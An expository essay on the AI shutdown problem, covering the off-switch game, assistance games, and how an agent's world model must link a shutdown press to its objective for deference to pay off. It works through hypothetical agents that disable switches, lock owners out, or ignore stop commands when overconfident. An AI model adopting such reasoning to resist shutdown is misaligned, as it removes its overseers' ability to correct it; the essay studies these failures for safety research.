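# Learned world models and whether a shutdown command is treated as evidence

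## What does it mean to treat a shutdown command as evidence?

The shutdown problem is how to build artificial agents that people can reliably stop. An agent, in this literature, is any system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a robot that fetches coffee or a language model that works through a list of coding tasks. An agent that can foresee being switched off may have a reason to prevent it, even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is easier to reach while the agent is running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell co-wrote, includes his line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

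The first formal attempts tried to remove that reason. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, considered an AI that someone would destroy with a detonator at the first sign of defection. The AI could escape this threat by seizing the detonator first, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the detonation. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to an agent with a shutdown button. If someone presses the button, a correction term sets the agent's expected score to what it expected to get by carrying on, so it gains nothing by preventing the press. They found that such an agent will not give up even a tiny amount of expected score to make sure that the machines it builds also stop on command. The agent also never treats the press as evidence that its goal might be wrong.

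If someone is clearing out a garage and the owner shouts "stop!" as they carry a box of papers to the skip, they learn that they have to stop and also that the owner probably wants the papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to design an artificial agent that would treat a shutdown command both as an order to stop and as evidence about what the person wants.

### What the agent has to represent

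A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what happens next, given the situation and what the agent does. A cook uses one when she turns down the flame before the milk boils over. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term by dynamics alone. To discuss shutdown, we only need a model that gives a probability for each possible next situation, given the present situation and the agent's action. Such a model can leave out a great deal and still be useful, but it has to cover people,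 since they are part of what happens next. A household robot's world model might predict that the owner comes home at six, and that on some evenings she hits the stop button.

The usual formulation leaves out uncertainty about the goal. In Zhu's version, the agent has to work out what kind of environment it is in, but it is given the task and the reward function (the rule that scores outcomes). Such an agent could predict kitchens and garages very well and still have no way to represent the possibility that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

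The objective parameter, written θ (theta), stands for whatever determines what the human wants. The human knows θ, and the agent has to infer it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a robot that makes office supplies for someone whose preferences it does not know. Here θ is a number between 0 and 1, and a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q to that person. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.9, then 90 paperclips are worth 81, the mixed batch 50, and 90 staples only 9, so a wrong guess can lose most of the possible value. θ can also be much more complex than a single number. In the Minecraft building game of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, it is the complete block-by-block plan of a house, with more than 10^400 possibilities. In both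 cases θ describes what the human wants, not what the robot wants. A robot that sees its owner go to the coffee machine every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

The agent's belief is its probability distribution over what it does not know, chiefly θ and the consequences of its actions. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, a host thinks a guest is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and the guest reaches for the teapot. If tea drinkers do that nine times in ten and coffee drinkers one time in ten, the host should now be 90% confident that the guest prefers tea. If the teapot is the only pot on the table and everybody reaches for it, the host learns nothing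 about the guest's preference and should stay at 50%.

A person's action is informative about θ only if the agent expects people who want different things to act differently. That expectation is the agent's human model, an estimate of how likely each human action is given the situation and θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. Her first block would be the same for either shape, so it doesn't change the robot's belief about which one she wants.

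In an assistance game, a human and an agent act in the same environment and share one objective, which only the human knows. It is like helping a friend cook a dish when only she knows the recipe. You both want the dinner to come out well, so you watch what she reaches for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this set-up as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Because both players receive the same reward, the human benefits from showing what she wants and the agent benefits from paying attention, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for teaching or learning.

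An assistant that treats corrections as evidence can learn a lot from a small one. In one episode from Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant builds the walls of a house too tall. The human breaks a single block off the top, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. If it had interpreted the missing block as damage, it would have put the block back.

### The rules of the off-switch game

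The off-switch game is about the simplest assistance game in which shutdown can arise. It has one human, one agent and one action the agent might take. The action is worth U_a to the human, which is positive if it helps her and negative if it harms her. She can tell which at the time, although she could not have written a rule in advance that covered every such case. The agent has only a belief about U_a, and U_a takes the place of θ here. The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, by disabling the switch or by any other means. It can announce the action and wait for her to either press the off switch or let the action go ahead. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero, as it is when she presses the switch.

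| The agent's choice | If the human would press the switch | If she would let the action go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U_a | U_a |
| Wait for her decision | 0 | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the amount in the table. Her inclination affects the outcome only in the middle row, because in the other two rows the agent has already decided it.

A robot clearing out a garage finds a box. Throwing it out is worth 10 if it holds old newspapers and −50 if it holds the deeds to the house, and the owner knows which it is. If the robot acts at once, it gets 10 or −50. If it switches itself off, it gets 0 for certain and leaves the garage full. If it holds up the box and waits, it gets 10 for newspapers, because the owner lets it continue, and 0 for deeds, because she stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the agent's reasoning in similar terms: if she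 allows the action, it must have been good for her, and if she doesn't, it was bad and shouldn't be done. This reasoning holds even when the agent is nearly sure the box is rubbish. Deference here means waiting for her choice and complying with it.

Both the example and the game are set up in the agent's favour. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) goes through the game's assumptions. The human and the agent share exactly the same payoff. Asking the human doesn't reduce that payoff, since an action is worth as much after a wait as it is when taken immediately. The human knows everything the agent knows, and there is only one round. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for real systems, and later papers have relaxed them in turn, but the simple version makes it easy to see what the human's decision contributes.

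### A person and a bolt of lightning

Suppose lightning hits the power line while the robot is carrying the box. The robot stops, just as it would have if the owner had hit the switch. When the power returns, it should pick up the box and continue, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the papers are important. If the owner had hit the switch, continuing would be a mistake, because she is much more likely to do that when the papers are important.

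Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this contrast to isolate what drives their result. They replace the human's decision with a fixed probability that the switch is pressed, regardless of what the action is worth. Waiting then leads at random to either the action or nothing, which on average cannot beat choosing the better of the two. The agent at best loses nothing by waiting and normally does better by deciding for itself, so it no longer has a reason to leave the switch alone.

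Whether pressing the off switch counts as evidence depends on how the agent models the press. If the modelled probability of a press depends on θ, a press is evidence and changes the agent's belief about the objective. If it doesn't depend on θ, a press is a mere event, like a power cut. A world model can predict presses accurately and still treat them as mere events. For example, it might correctly forecast from the calendar alone that the owner presses the switch one evening in thirty. An agent with that model has the same kind of reason to disable the switch as to guard against power cuts, since both interrupt its work without changing its belief about the objective.

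*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes the alternative as "being switched off is evidence that continuing was bad by the agent's own lights". The phrase "by the agent's own lights" is accurate because the agent's aim was always to do what the human wants.

Some human presses reveal little more than a lightning strike on the switch would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow with a child who turns on manual mode by accident. The car should give control to the owner but not to the child. How much a press reveals depends on how much its probability varies with what is actually wanted, and for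 a toddler it hardly varies.

Uncertainty about its objective is not enough to make an agent treat a shutdown command as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that is unsure of its reward but can never learn more about it behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average. The command must also be able to reduce the agent's particular uncertainty. A year earlier, Soares and colleagues gave an example where it could not, as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Their agent has orders to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and is unsure only of what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. A shutdown command from a horrified programmer is evidence about whether to drug people at all, but the agent is not unsure about that.

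### Off switches and shutdown commands

An off switch stops the agent whether or not it agrees, while a shutdown command is an instruction to stop that the agent must carry out itself and so could disregard. The difference is like that between turning off a cook's gas at the main and asking the cook to stop cooking. We can call the human's act a press in both cases. A switch raises the question of whether the agent will leave it alone before the press, and a command raises the further question of whether the agent will comply.

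Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, lay out the steps that lead to shutdown: the agent's earlier decisions, the human's request, and the agent's decision to obey. Pulling the plug skips the decision to obey. Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time that people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it might respond to the request by opening a new chat window. Work on the subject increasingly lists these two failures separately. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a general shutdown request, and asks both that agents shut down on request and that they not try to prevent requests. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent one objective for deference and another for preserving access to the switch.

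A shutdown command also provides evidence at a different time than a real off switch does. Once an off switch has worked, no running agent is left to learn from it, so in the off-switch game the agent works out in advance what a press would mean. An agent that receives a command is still running, so it can update its belief and then choose. Milli and colleagues model orders in general this way. At each step the human orders an action, the robot takes the order as information about θ, and it then does whatever looks best on its own estimate, which may not be what she ordered. The robot therefore obeys a stop command only if it infers that stopping is best. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, states that an agent that learns values from people has an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction provided that the instruction carries information about which actions are valuable.

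An agent can also comply without inferring anything from the command. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. On Thorstad's explanation, the dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but its preference changes once it is asked to drop it. It need not have changed its opinion of the thing itself. The crude equivalent for an artificial agent is to hard-code the response, so that the agent stops whenever it receives the command, whatever its estimate of θ. Carey also examines this approach, which works for commands that reach the agent. But an agent with a faulty objective may avoid situations in which anyone could give the command, because it knows it would obey.

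## What must a world model represent for waiting to be worthwhile?

An agent that expects a human's decision to improve the outcome has no reason to avoid her, even if she could stop it. Whether it expects this depends on how its world model connects her decision to the value of the action.

Suppose a robot gardener is about to dig out an old rose bush. There is a 70% chance that the owner wants it gone, which would make digging it out worth +10 to her, and a 30% chance that she treasures it, which would make digging it out worth −20. Digging is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Switching off is worth 0, so a robot that has to decide alone will dig.

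If the owner stops the job exactly when it would harm her, a robot that waits for her decision gets 10 in seven cases out of ten and 0 in the other three, so waiting is worth 7 on average. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of letting her decide minus the value of the robot's best choice made alone, which here is 7 − 1 = 6.

A second robot has the same belief about the bush and also expects a press 30% of the time, but in its model the press is unrelated to how much the bush matters to her. Waiting gives it a 70% chance of doing a job worth 1 on average, for an expected value of 0.7. Bypassing her and digging has an expected value of 1, so the robot does better not to wait.

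| | Press depends on the value of the job | Press is independent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a press | 30% | 30% |
| Value of acting at once | 1 | 1 |
| Value of waiting | 7 | 0.7 |
| Incentive to wait (Δ) | 6 | −0.3 |
| Best choice | Wait | Bypass the owner |

Both robots forecast a 30% chance that the owner will press the button before the job, so scoring those forecasts cannot distinguish them. They differ in how they connect a press to whether she wants the job done. The first robot predicts that she never stops a job she wants and never allows one she would regret. The second gives each of those mistakes a 21% chance.

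### The covariance condition

The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let π(U) be the probability that she lets it go ahead when it has that value. A press leads to an outcome worth zero, so waiting is worth the average of π(U) × U over the agent's belief. Writing E for that average, the definition of covariance splits it into two parts:

E[πU] = E[π] E[U] + Cov(π, U)

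The covariance is positive if the human is more likely to allow the action when it is worth more, and zero if her decision is unrelated to its value.

To find Δ, we subtract the value of the agent's best choice alone. If E[U] is positive, that choice is to act, and the subtraction leaves Cov(π, U) − E[U](1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the chance of a press. If E[U] is negative, the agent would switch itself off for 0, which leaves Cov(π, U) − |E[U]| E[π], where E[π] is the chance that she lets the action go ahead. Either way, the last factor is the probability that she overrules the agent's own best guess:

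Δ = Cov(π, U) − |E[U]| × Pr(she overrules the agent)

For the first robot, the covariance is 7 − 0.7 × 1 = 6.3. The owner overrules it 30% of the time and E[U] is 1, so we subtract 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and Δ is 6. For the second robot, the covariance is zero, so Δ is −0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the subtracted term as the loss the agent would expect if presses were random. Their argument about a human who presses with a fixed probability is the case where the covariance is zero.

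Their Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Δ is then the smaller of the expected benefit from the good cases and the expected harm from the bad ones. For the rose bush, waiting keeps 7 of benefit compared with switching off and avoids 6 of harm compared with digging at once, so Δ is 6. Neither the benefit nor the harm can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the agent gives any probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better.

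Corollary 1 covers an agent that is certain of U. Such an agent treats U as a constant, which has zero covariance with anything, so it can never gain by waiting. At best it breaks even, and only if the human never overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore conclude that waiting is optimal for this agent if and only if the human is rational. A robot that is sure the bush should go, and expects the owner to stop it one time in a hundred, does better to lock the owner out of the garden. Being certain of U has the same effect as treating the shutdown press as unrelated to U, because both reduce the covariance to zero.

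Theorem 2 applies when the agent's belief about U is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she corrects the agent. This is the covariance condition again, because by Stein's lemma, the covariance of a Gaussian U with a smooth function of U equals the variance of U times the function's average slope. The Gaussian form separates the agent's uncertainty (σ²) from the human's responsiveness (π′), both of which are necessary for waiting to be worthwhile.

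Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer could secure deference by making an agent extremely unsure. In their simulation, a designer builds a robot for customers with varying tastes, and the robot gets a noisy reading of what each customer wants. Inflating the robot's uncertainty made it more likely to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Past that point, it served customers worse. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, since a robot that knows almost nothing about its customer cannot tell which action to propose.

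### What the model has to connect

For the covariance to be nonzero, the human model and the reward estimate must depend on the same θ. Suppose an engineer trains one network to predict what the owner will do and another to predict how much she will like the result, each with its own estimate of her tastes. Both networks may be accurate. But if the robot treats the two estimates as separate unknowns, then assuming in the first network that she treasures the bush, and would therefore press, does not lower the value the robot expects from digging. The covariance is zero and waiting is worth 0.7 again, even though the human model contains a lot of information about her tastes.

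The robot must also be uncertain about something that affects her choice. Suppose it knows she wants the bush moved but doesn't know whether a frost will kill it. The value of the job then depends heavily on the frost, but her decision depends on the frost only if she has seen the forecast.

The model's prediction of whether the owner will press the switch must also depend on which action the robot proposes. Suppose the robot considers replanting the bush by the front door, which is worth +10 if she treasures it and −20 if she wants it gone. Replanting is worth −11 on average, but waiting for a rational owner is worth 3, because she allows it only in the 30% of cases where she would like it. Now suppose the model has learned a cruder rule, that owners who treasure their bushes press the switch whatever the robot is doing. It would then predict that she stops the replanting if she treasures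 the bush and allows it if she wants the bush gone, so waiting would be worth −14. This rule depends on θ and works for digging, but for replanting it would lead the robot to switch itself off rather than ask.

A human can only respond to the proposed action if she knows what it is, and in the off-switch game the agent tells her. Carey and Everitt use a related condition in their proof that an assistance-game agent can meet their standard for shutdown. They assume, among other things, that the agent knows what the human has observed and that she doesn't request shutdown when it isn't needed. If the owner looks out of the window and sees only a robot with a spade, her silence is weak evidence that she approves of this particular hole. An agent with private information may have a reason to bypass even a rational human.

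The model must also correctly predict what pressing the switch does. Waiting is worth 7 only if pressing the switch prevents the harm and does no damage of its own. If the robot predicts that the digging will go ahead whatever she does, waiting is worth 1, the same as acting. If it predicts that an interruption will leave a half-dug bush, with a loss of c, waiting is worth 7 − 0.3c. That is still better than acting until c reaches 20, when stopping does as much damage as the mistake it prevents. If asking causes a fixed loss either way, such as from a delay, that loss can be as high as 6 before the robot prefers to go ahead.

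Even a model that represents all this correctly may not protect the switch if the agent can get the information it needs another way. The robot might be able to learn from the owner's photograph albums what the bush means. It could then lock the gate, look through the albums and dig only if the answer is favourable, which is also worth 7. Waiting would then have no advantage, and even a small delay would make it the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, since in their game the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about the objective.

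### When the human makes mistakes

People sometimes press the off switch by accident, and sometimes they miss a problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. She is rational at β = 0, and her decisions approach coin flips as β grows. In the rose bush example, an owner with β = 10 allows a good job 73% of the time and a bad one 12% of the time, and waiting for her is worth about 4.4. At β = 100, she allows a good job 52% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.97, slightly less than acting alone.

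*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that five numbers determine whether waiting beats acting: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. This holds for any belief, bell-shaped or not, and any pattern of human error that depends on U. Waiting is better when the harm the human is expected to prevent exceeds the benefit she is expected to block by mistake.

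Let G be the expected benefit from the good cases and L the expected harm from the bad ones, and suppose the owner errs at the same rate in both. If the robot would otherwise act, waiting for her decision is worthwhile as long as her error rate is below L/(G + L). For the rose bush, that threshold is 6/13, or about 46%, so the robot should wait even for an owner who is right only 55% of the time. The threshold is this high because the expected benefit and harm are nearly equal.

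A confident agent tolerates far less human error than an uncertain one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a clear task and a very unreliable human, an unaccompanied toddler. Suppose carrying on to preschool is worth +10 with probability 0.98 and −20 with probability 0.02, an average of 9.4. If the toddler hits the off button 30% of the time for no reason, leaving the decision to the toddler is worth about 6.6, so the car should ignore the button. But with the same figures, the car would also bypass an adult who made the wrong call more than 4% of the time. Ignoring the toddler is sensible, but an overconfident car would ignore its owner by the same calculation. The two cases differ only in whether the car's confidence is justified, and the car can't settle that by consulting the same belief again.

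Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for a robot that receives a series of orders. The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. When she isn't, a robot that infers what she wants and acts on it can do better for her than one that follows every order. The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct, but they think real models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly contain errors. They recommend that designers choose approximations that err on the side of obedience.

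In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that has to learn a human's tastes from data. She first sends it her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot fits a Gaussian process to these choices, which gives it a probability distribution over functions describing how much she likes each amount. It can then cook a new recipe, keep to her usual one, or let her choose, and she may choose wrongly because she can't always tell similar risottos apart. If she is rational, letting her choose is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes errors, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her tastes, and even then, whether deferring is better depends on the size of the errors and of the uncertainty. If asking her carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of her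 tastes never defers, even if she is rational.

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 sets of tastes and gave the robot 30 noisy choices from each. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never deferred. Three others computed a distribution over possible tastes in different ways, and their decisions differed little. The covariance condition explains why the first robot never deferred, since a single estimate makes U a fixed number. More accurate predictions of everything else in the kitchen would not have made it defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't estimate what people want with a model that provides no measure of uncertainty, such as an ordinary neural network. A neural network that kept a distribution over her tastes would avoid this problem.

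### Can the agent be trusted to do the calculation?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the theorem also relies on implausibly strong assumptions about the agent. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and has perfect access to the human's preferences.

In Neth's main example, which concerns access to preferences, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is perfectly reliable. The gain is only half a point because Rob is already 90% sure she would approve. But her answer might be misleading, because the line is noisy or because she isn't being honest, perhaps even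 with herself. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking once it is confident enough.

Rob may be right to discount Alice's answer if it is more likely to mislead than to help, just as the car should ignore the toddler. Neth accepts that this is reasonable when Rob's prior belief is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If Rob's willingness to wait depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. By the threshold above, a robot that wrongly believes L is tiny will accept almost no human error.

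Milli and colleagues partly avoid relying on the prior by considering a robot that ignores it and adopts whichever θ makes the human's orders most likely. The robot follows her first order as long as that order would be best under some θ it can represent, but it becomes less obedient as it learns. Its behavior stays the same if it misjudges how erratic she is.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. When Rob defers, it gives up the option of booking after Alice says "no". If it could keep that option, listening to her would never make it worse off, but it might ignore her answer. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said. A system can ignore a shutdown command in the same way, but it can't ignore an off switch.

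The other two assumptions concern how the agent values information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that some alternative decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to receive free information, because it can mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should assign some probability to updating incorrectly, which may give it a reason to refuse free information.

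These worries apply to commands more than to switches. With a working switch and a human who never errs, waiting gives the agent U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. That is at least as good as acting or switching off in every case, so the agent can see that waiting is best without averaging over its beliefs or updating them afterwards. Neth makes a similar distinction. If the human's answer takes effect automatically, the danger is that the agent expects misleading signals, whereas an agent that still chooses after hearing the answer may prefer not to hear it.

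Neth argues that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, even if such failures are very rare. He also sees no good reason to expect them to be rare, because misleading signals about preferences are common. He doesn't think designers should build an agent that assumes people never mislead, because its false model of human psychology would handicap it in many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

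### Deference that doesn't depend on the calculation

If the incentive to wait is this sensitive to the agent's beliefs, designers can try to get deference another way. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses an assumption more basic than any of Neth's, that the agent is already trying to maximise the human's utility. The off-switch result applies only to such an agent, and building one is a difficult open problem. The paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing the modified goal accepts updates.

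Another approach is to rank obedience above the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a follow-up to the signalling game, proposes giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No improvement to the garden could then outweigh ignoring a stop command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a similar ranking to prove that an agent will accept correction in a version of the off-switch game where neither player sees everything. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this proof doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

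An agent built this way can stop for the same reason as the second robot, even if its model treats the press as unrelated to the rose bush. It stops for the owner and would also stop for the toddler. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the agent worse at its job. Under Benavoli and colleagues' rule, the human prefers shutdown when she says "shut down" and prefers the agent to stay on when she says not to. The rule is simple to state, but they expect it to be hard to learn from examples of human preferences.

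## How does an agent turn a shutdown into an update about the objective?

To update on a shutdown command by Bayes' rule, an agent needs the command's likelihood, which is the probability, under each possible objective θ, that the human would have given it.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to find that probability. They assume that much of what a person does around a robot is a choice between options, and that she tends to pick the option that serves her better. Someone who lined up the shoes by the front door could have left them in a heap, so a robot that finds them in a row can infer that she likes them tidy, even if she didn't mean to tell it anything.

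To use this idea, the agent has to know which options the human had and what each would have meant for its own behaviour. It needs the second part because a reward function scores the agent's actions, not the human's. If the human leaves the off switch alone, the agent completes its trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and actions in the task. If she presses the switch, the agent follows the same trajectory up to that moment and then stands still. The agent can therefore treat a press as a comparison in which she preferred the interrupted trajectory to the complete one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had set this up for a single action, and Jeon and colleagues extended it to tasks with many steps.

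### The formula for a press

The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann model of choice, which extends the noisily rational human of the off-switch game to any set of options:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r_θ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r_θ(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option she chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ she had, including c. ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, and r_θ scores a whole trajectory for a human whose objective is θ. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always chooses the best option when β is large. This is the reverse of β in the off-switch game, where a larger value means less reliable choices.

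For an off switch there are only two options, so the formula becomes:

P(off | θ) = exp(β · r_θ(ξ_off)) / [exp(β · r_θ(ξ_off)) + exp(β · r_θ(ξ_R))]

ξ_R is the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and ξ_off is the same trajectory up to the press, followed by standing still. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If β is 1 and stopping is better by 2, she presses 88% of the time. If stopping is worse by 2, she presses 12% of the time.

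If the human never makes mistakes, a press rules out every θ under which finishing would have been better than stopping. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used rules of this kind to compare emergency stops with demonstrations, corrections and choices between two trajectories. Stops narrowed down the objective least, both with five pieces of feedback and with an unlimited number. Each stop gives only one inequality about one trajectory. The robot learns that the human preferred stopping to finishing that trajectory, but not which part the human objected to or what the human would have liked instead.

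### The future that the press prevented

The press stops the robot before it completes ξ_R, so the robot has to predict the rest with its world model. An error in that prediction changes what the robot infers from the press.

Suppose a robot mower is crossing the lawn towards a flower bed when the owner stops it. Cutting the rest of the grass is worth 2 to an owner who likes it short and −2 to one who likes it long. Mowing down the flowers is worth −10 if she wants them and 0 if she doesn't. Standing still is worth 0, and β is 1.

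| What the owner wants | Belief before the press | Belief after, if the mower predicts it would have hit the flowers | Belief after, if it predicts it would have turned in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short grass, flowers kept | 60% | 83% | 37% |
| Short grass, flowers don't matter | 30% | 5% | 18% |
| Long grass, flowers don't matter | 10% | 12% | 45% |

If the mower was about to drive into the bed and predicts this correctly, it assigns a higher probability to her wanting the flowers. If it wrongly predicts that it would have turned in time, the flowers were in no danger under that prediction, so the most likely explanation for the press is that she likes long grass. The mower then assigns a lower probability to her wanting the flowers, even though she stopped it to save them. It applied Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, so a better learning rule would not have helped.

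The update also depends on what the agent predicts will happen after it stops. A robot that stops while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire. If its model leaves out the fire, the robot will underestimate how bad letting it continue must have looked to someone who shut it down despite that risk.

The formula also can't treat a shutdown as a response to something the agent has already done. If a trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' scores, everything before the press appears in both trajectories and cancels out. But people often react late. If an owner stops the mower because it has just cut through the garden hose, the mower would look for something wrong with the rest of the lawn.

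The owner also has to predict the future, and her prediction may differ from the mower's. If she wrongly thinks the mower is about to hit the flowers, her press still shows that she wants to keep them, but only a mower that considers what she expected can infer this. Jeon and colleagues compare the robot's behaviour with what the human expected when they model punishment, but they use the robot's actual trajectory when they model the off switch.

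*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) avoids this mismatch by assuming that the human can see the robot's planned trajectory and chooses when to stop it from all possible moments. A stop at the edge of the flower bed then shows that she preferred stopping there to stopping halfway across the lawn, so the robot gets evidence that she likes the grass cut and that she wants the flowers.

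### From a press to a decision

The robot gardener again assigns a 70% chance that digging out the rose bush is worth +10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. This time the owner has no switch and can only tell it to stop. Suppose there is a 90% chance she would do so if digging would be bad and a 20% chance if it would be good. The Boltzmann formula with β = 0.12 gives similar figures, 92% and 23%.

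When the command comes, the bad case gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the good case gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which rescale to probabilities of 66% and 34%. The expected value of digging was 1 before the command and is now 0.34 × 10 − 0.66 × 20, or about −9.8. Stopping is worth 0, so the robot complies.

Another robot has the same belief about the bush and expects the same number of commands, but its model treats them as random. It multiplies the probability of both cases by 0.41, and rescaling cancels this out. Digging is still worth 1, so the robot keeps digging, even though it may have understood the command.

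The command doesn't have to be very reliable for the first robot to obey it. Digging was only just worthwhile to begin with, so she need only be about 17% more likely to object to a bad job than to a good one. A more confident robot needs stronger evidence. If she presses the button with probability 0.9 for a bad job and 0.2 for a good one, the robot stops only if it was less than 90% sure beforehand that the job was good. If it was 98% sure, it treats the command as evidence and lowers its confidence to about 92%, but digging is still worth about 7.5, so it disobeys and carries on.

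The owner could repeat the command. Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, which assumes that each is independent of the others once θ is known. On that assumption, the 98% robot would stop at the third command. But if the robot suspects that she has confused this bush with another, it would expect her to make the same mistake every time, so repeating the command would give it little new evidence and it might never stop.

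The robot that began at 70% would also have waited for her before digging, because it expects that if she pressed the button, it would agree with her decision. This expectation is another form of the covariance condition.

These results depend on β, which the agent has to estimate. Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of getting it wrong in gridworlds, small simulated maps on which a robot moves from square to square. One robot assumed that β was 1, and another first estimated β from feedback about objectives it already knew. Overestimating the human's reliability did much more harm than underestimating it. If she makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, but without mistakes that objective remains among the best explanations of her feedback at any β. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β.

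That advice is about learning objectives accurately. It can backfire for shutdown, because a designer who chooses a low β to be cautious could end up with a robot that ignores commands. At β = 0, the robot treats a command as random and carries on. With the payoffs in the rose bush example, it starts to ignore commands once its assumed β drops below about 0.011.

### What silence shows

If the owner hears what the robot is about to do and says nothing, her silence is also evidence. She stays silent with probability 0.8 if the job is good and 0.1 if it is bad, so her silence raises the robot's confidence that the job is good from 70% to 95%, and the expected value of digging rises to about 8.5. Whenever a press is evidence, silence must be too, because the expected values of digging after a press and after silence, weighted by the probability of each, must average to the value before either.

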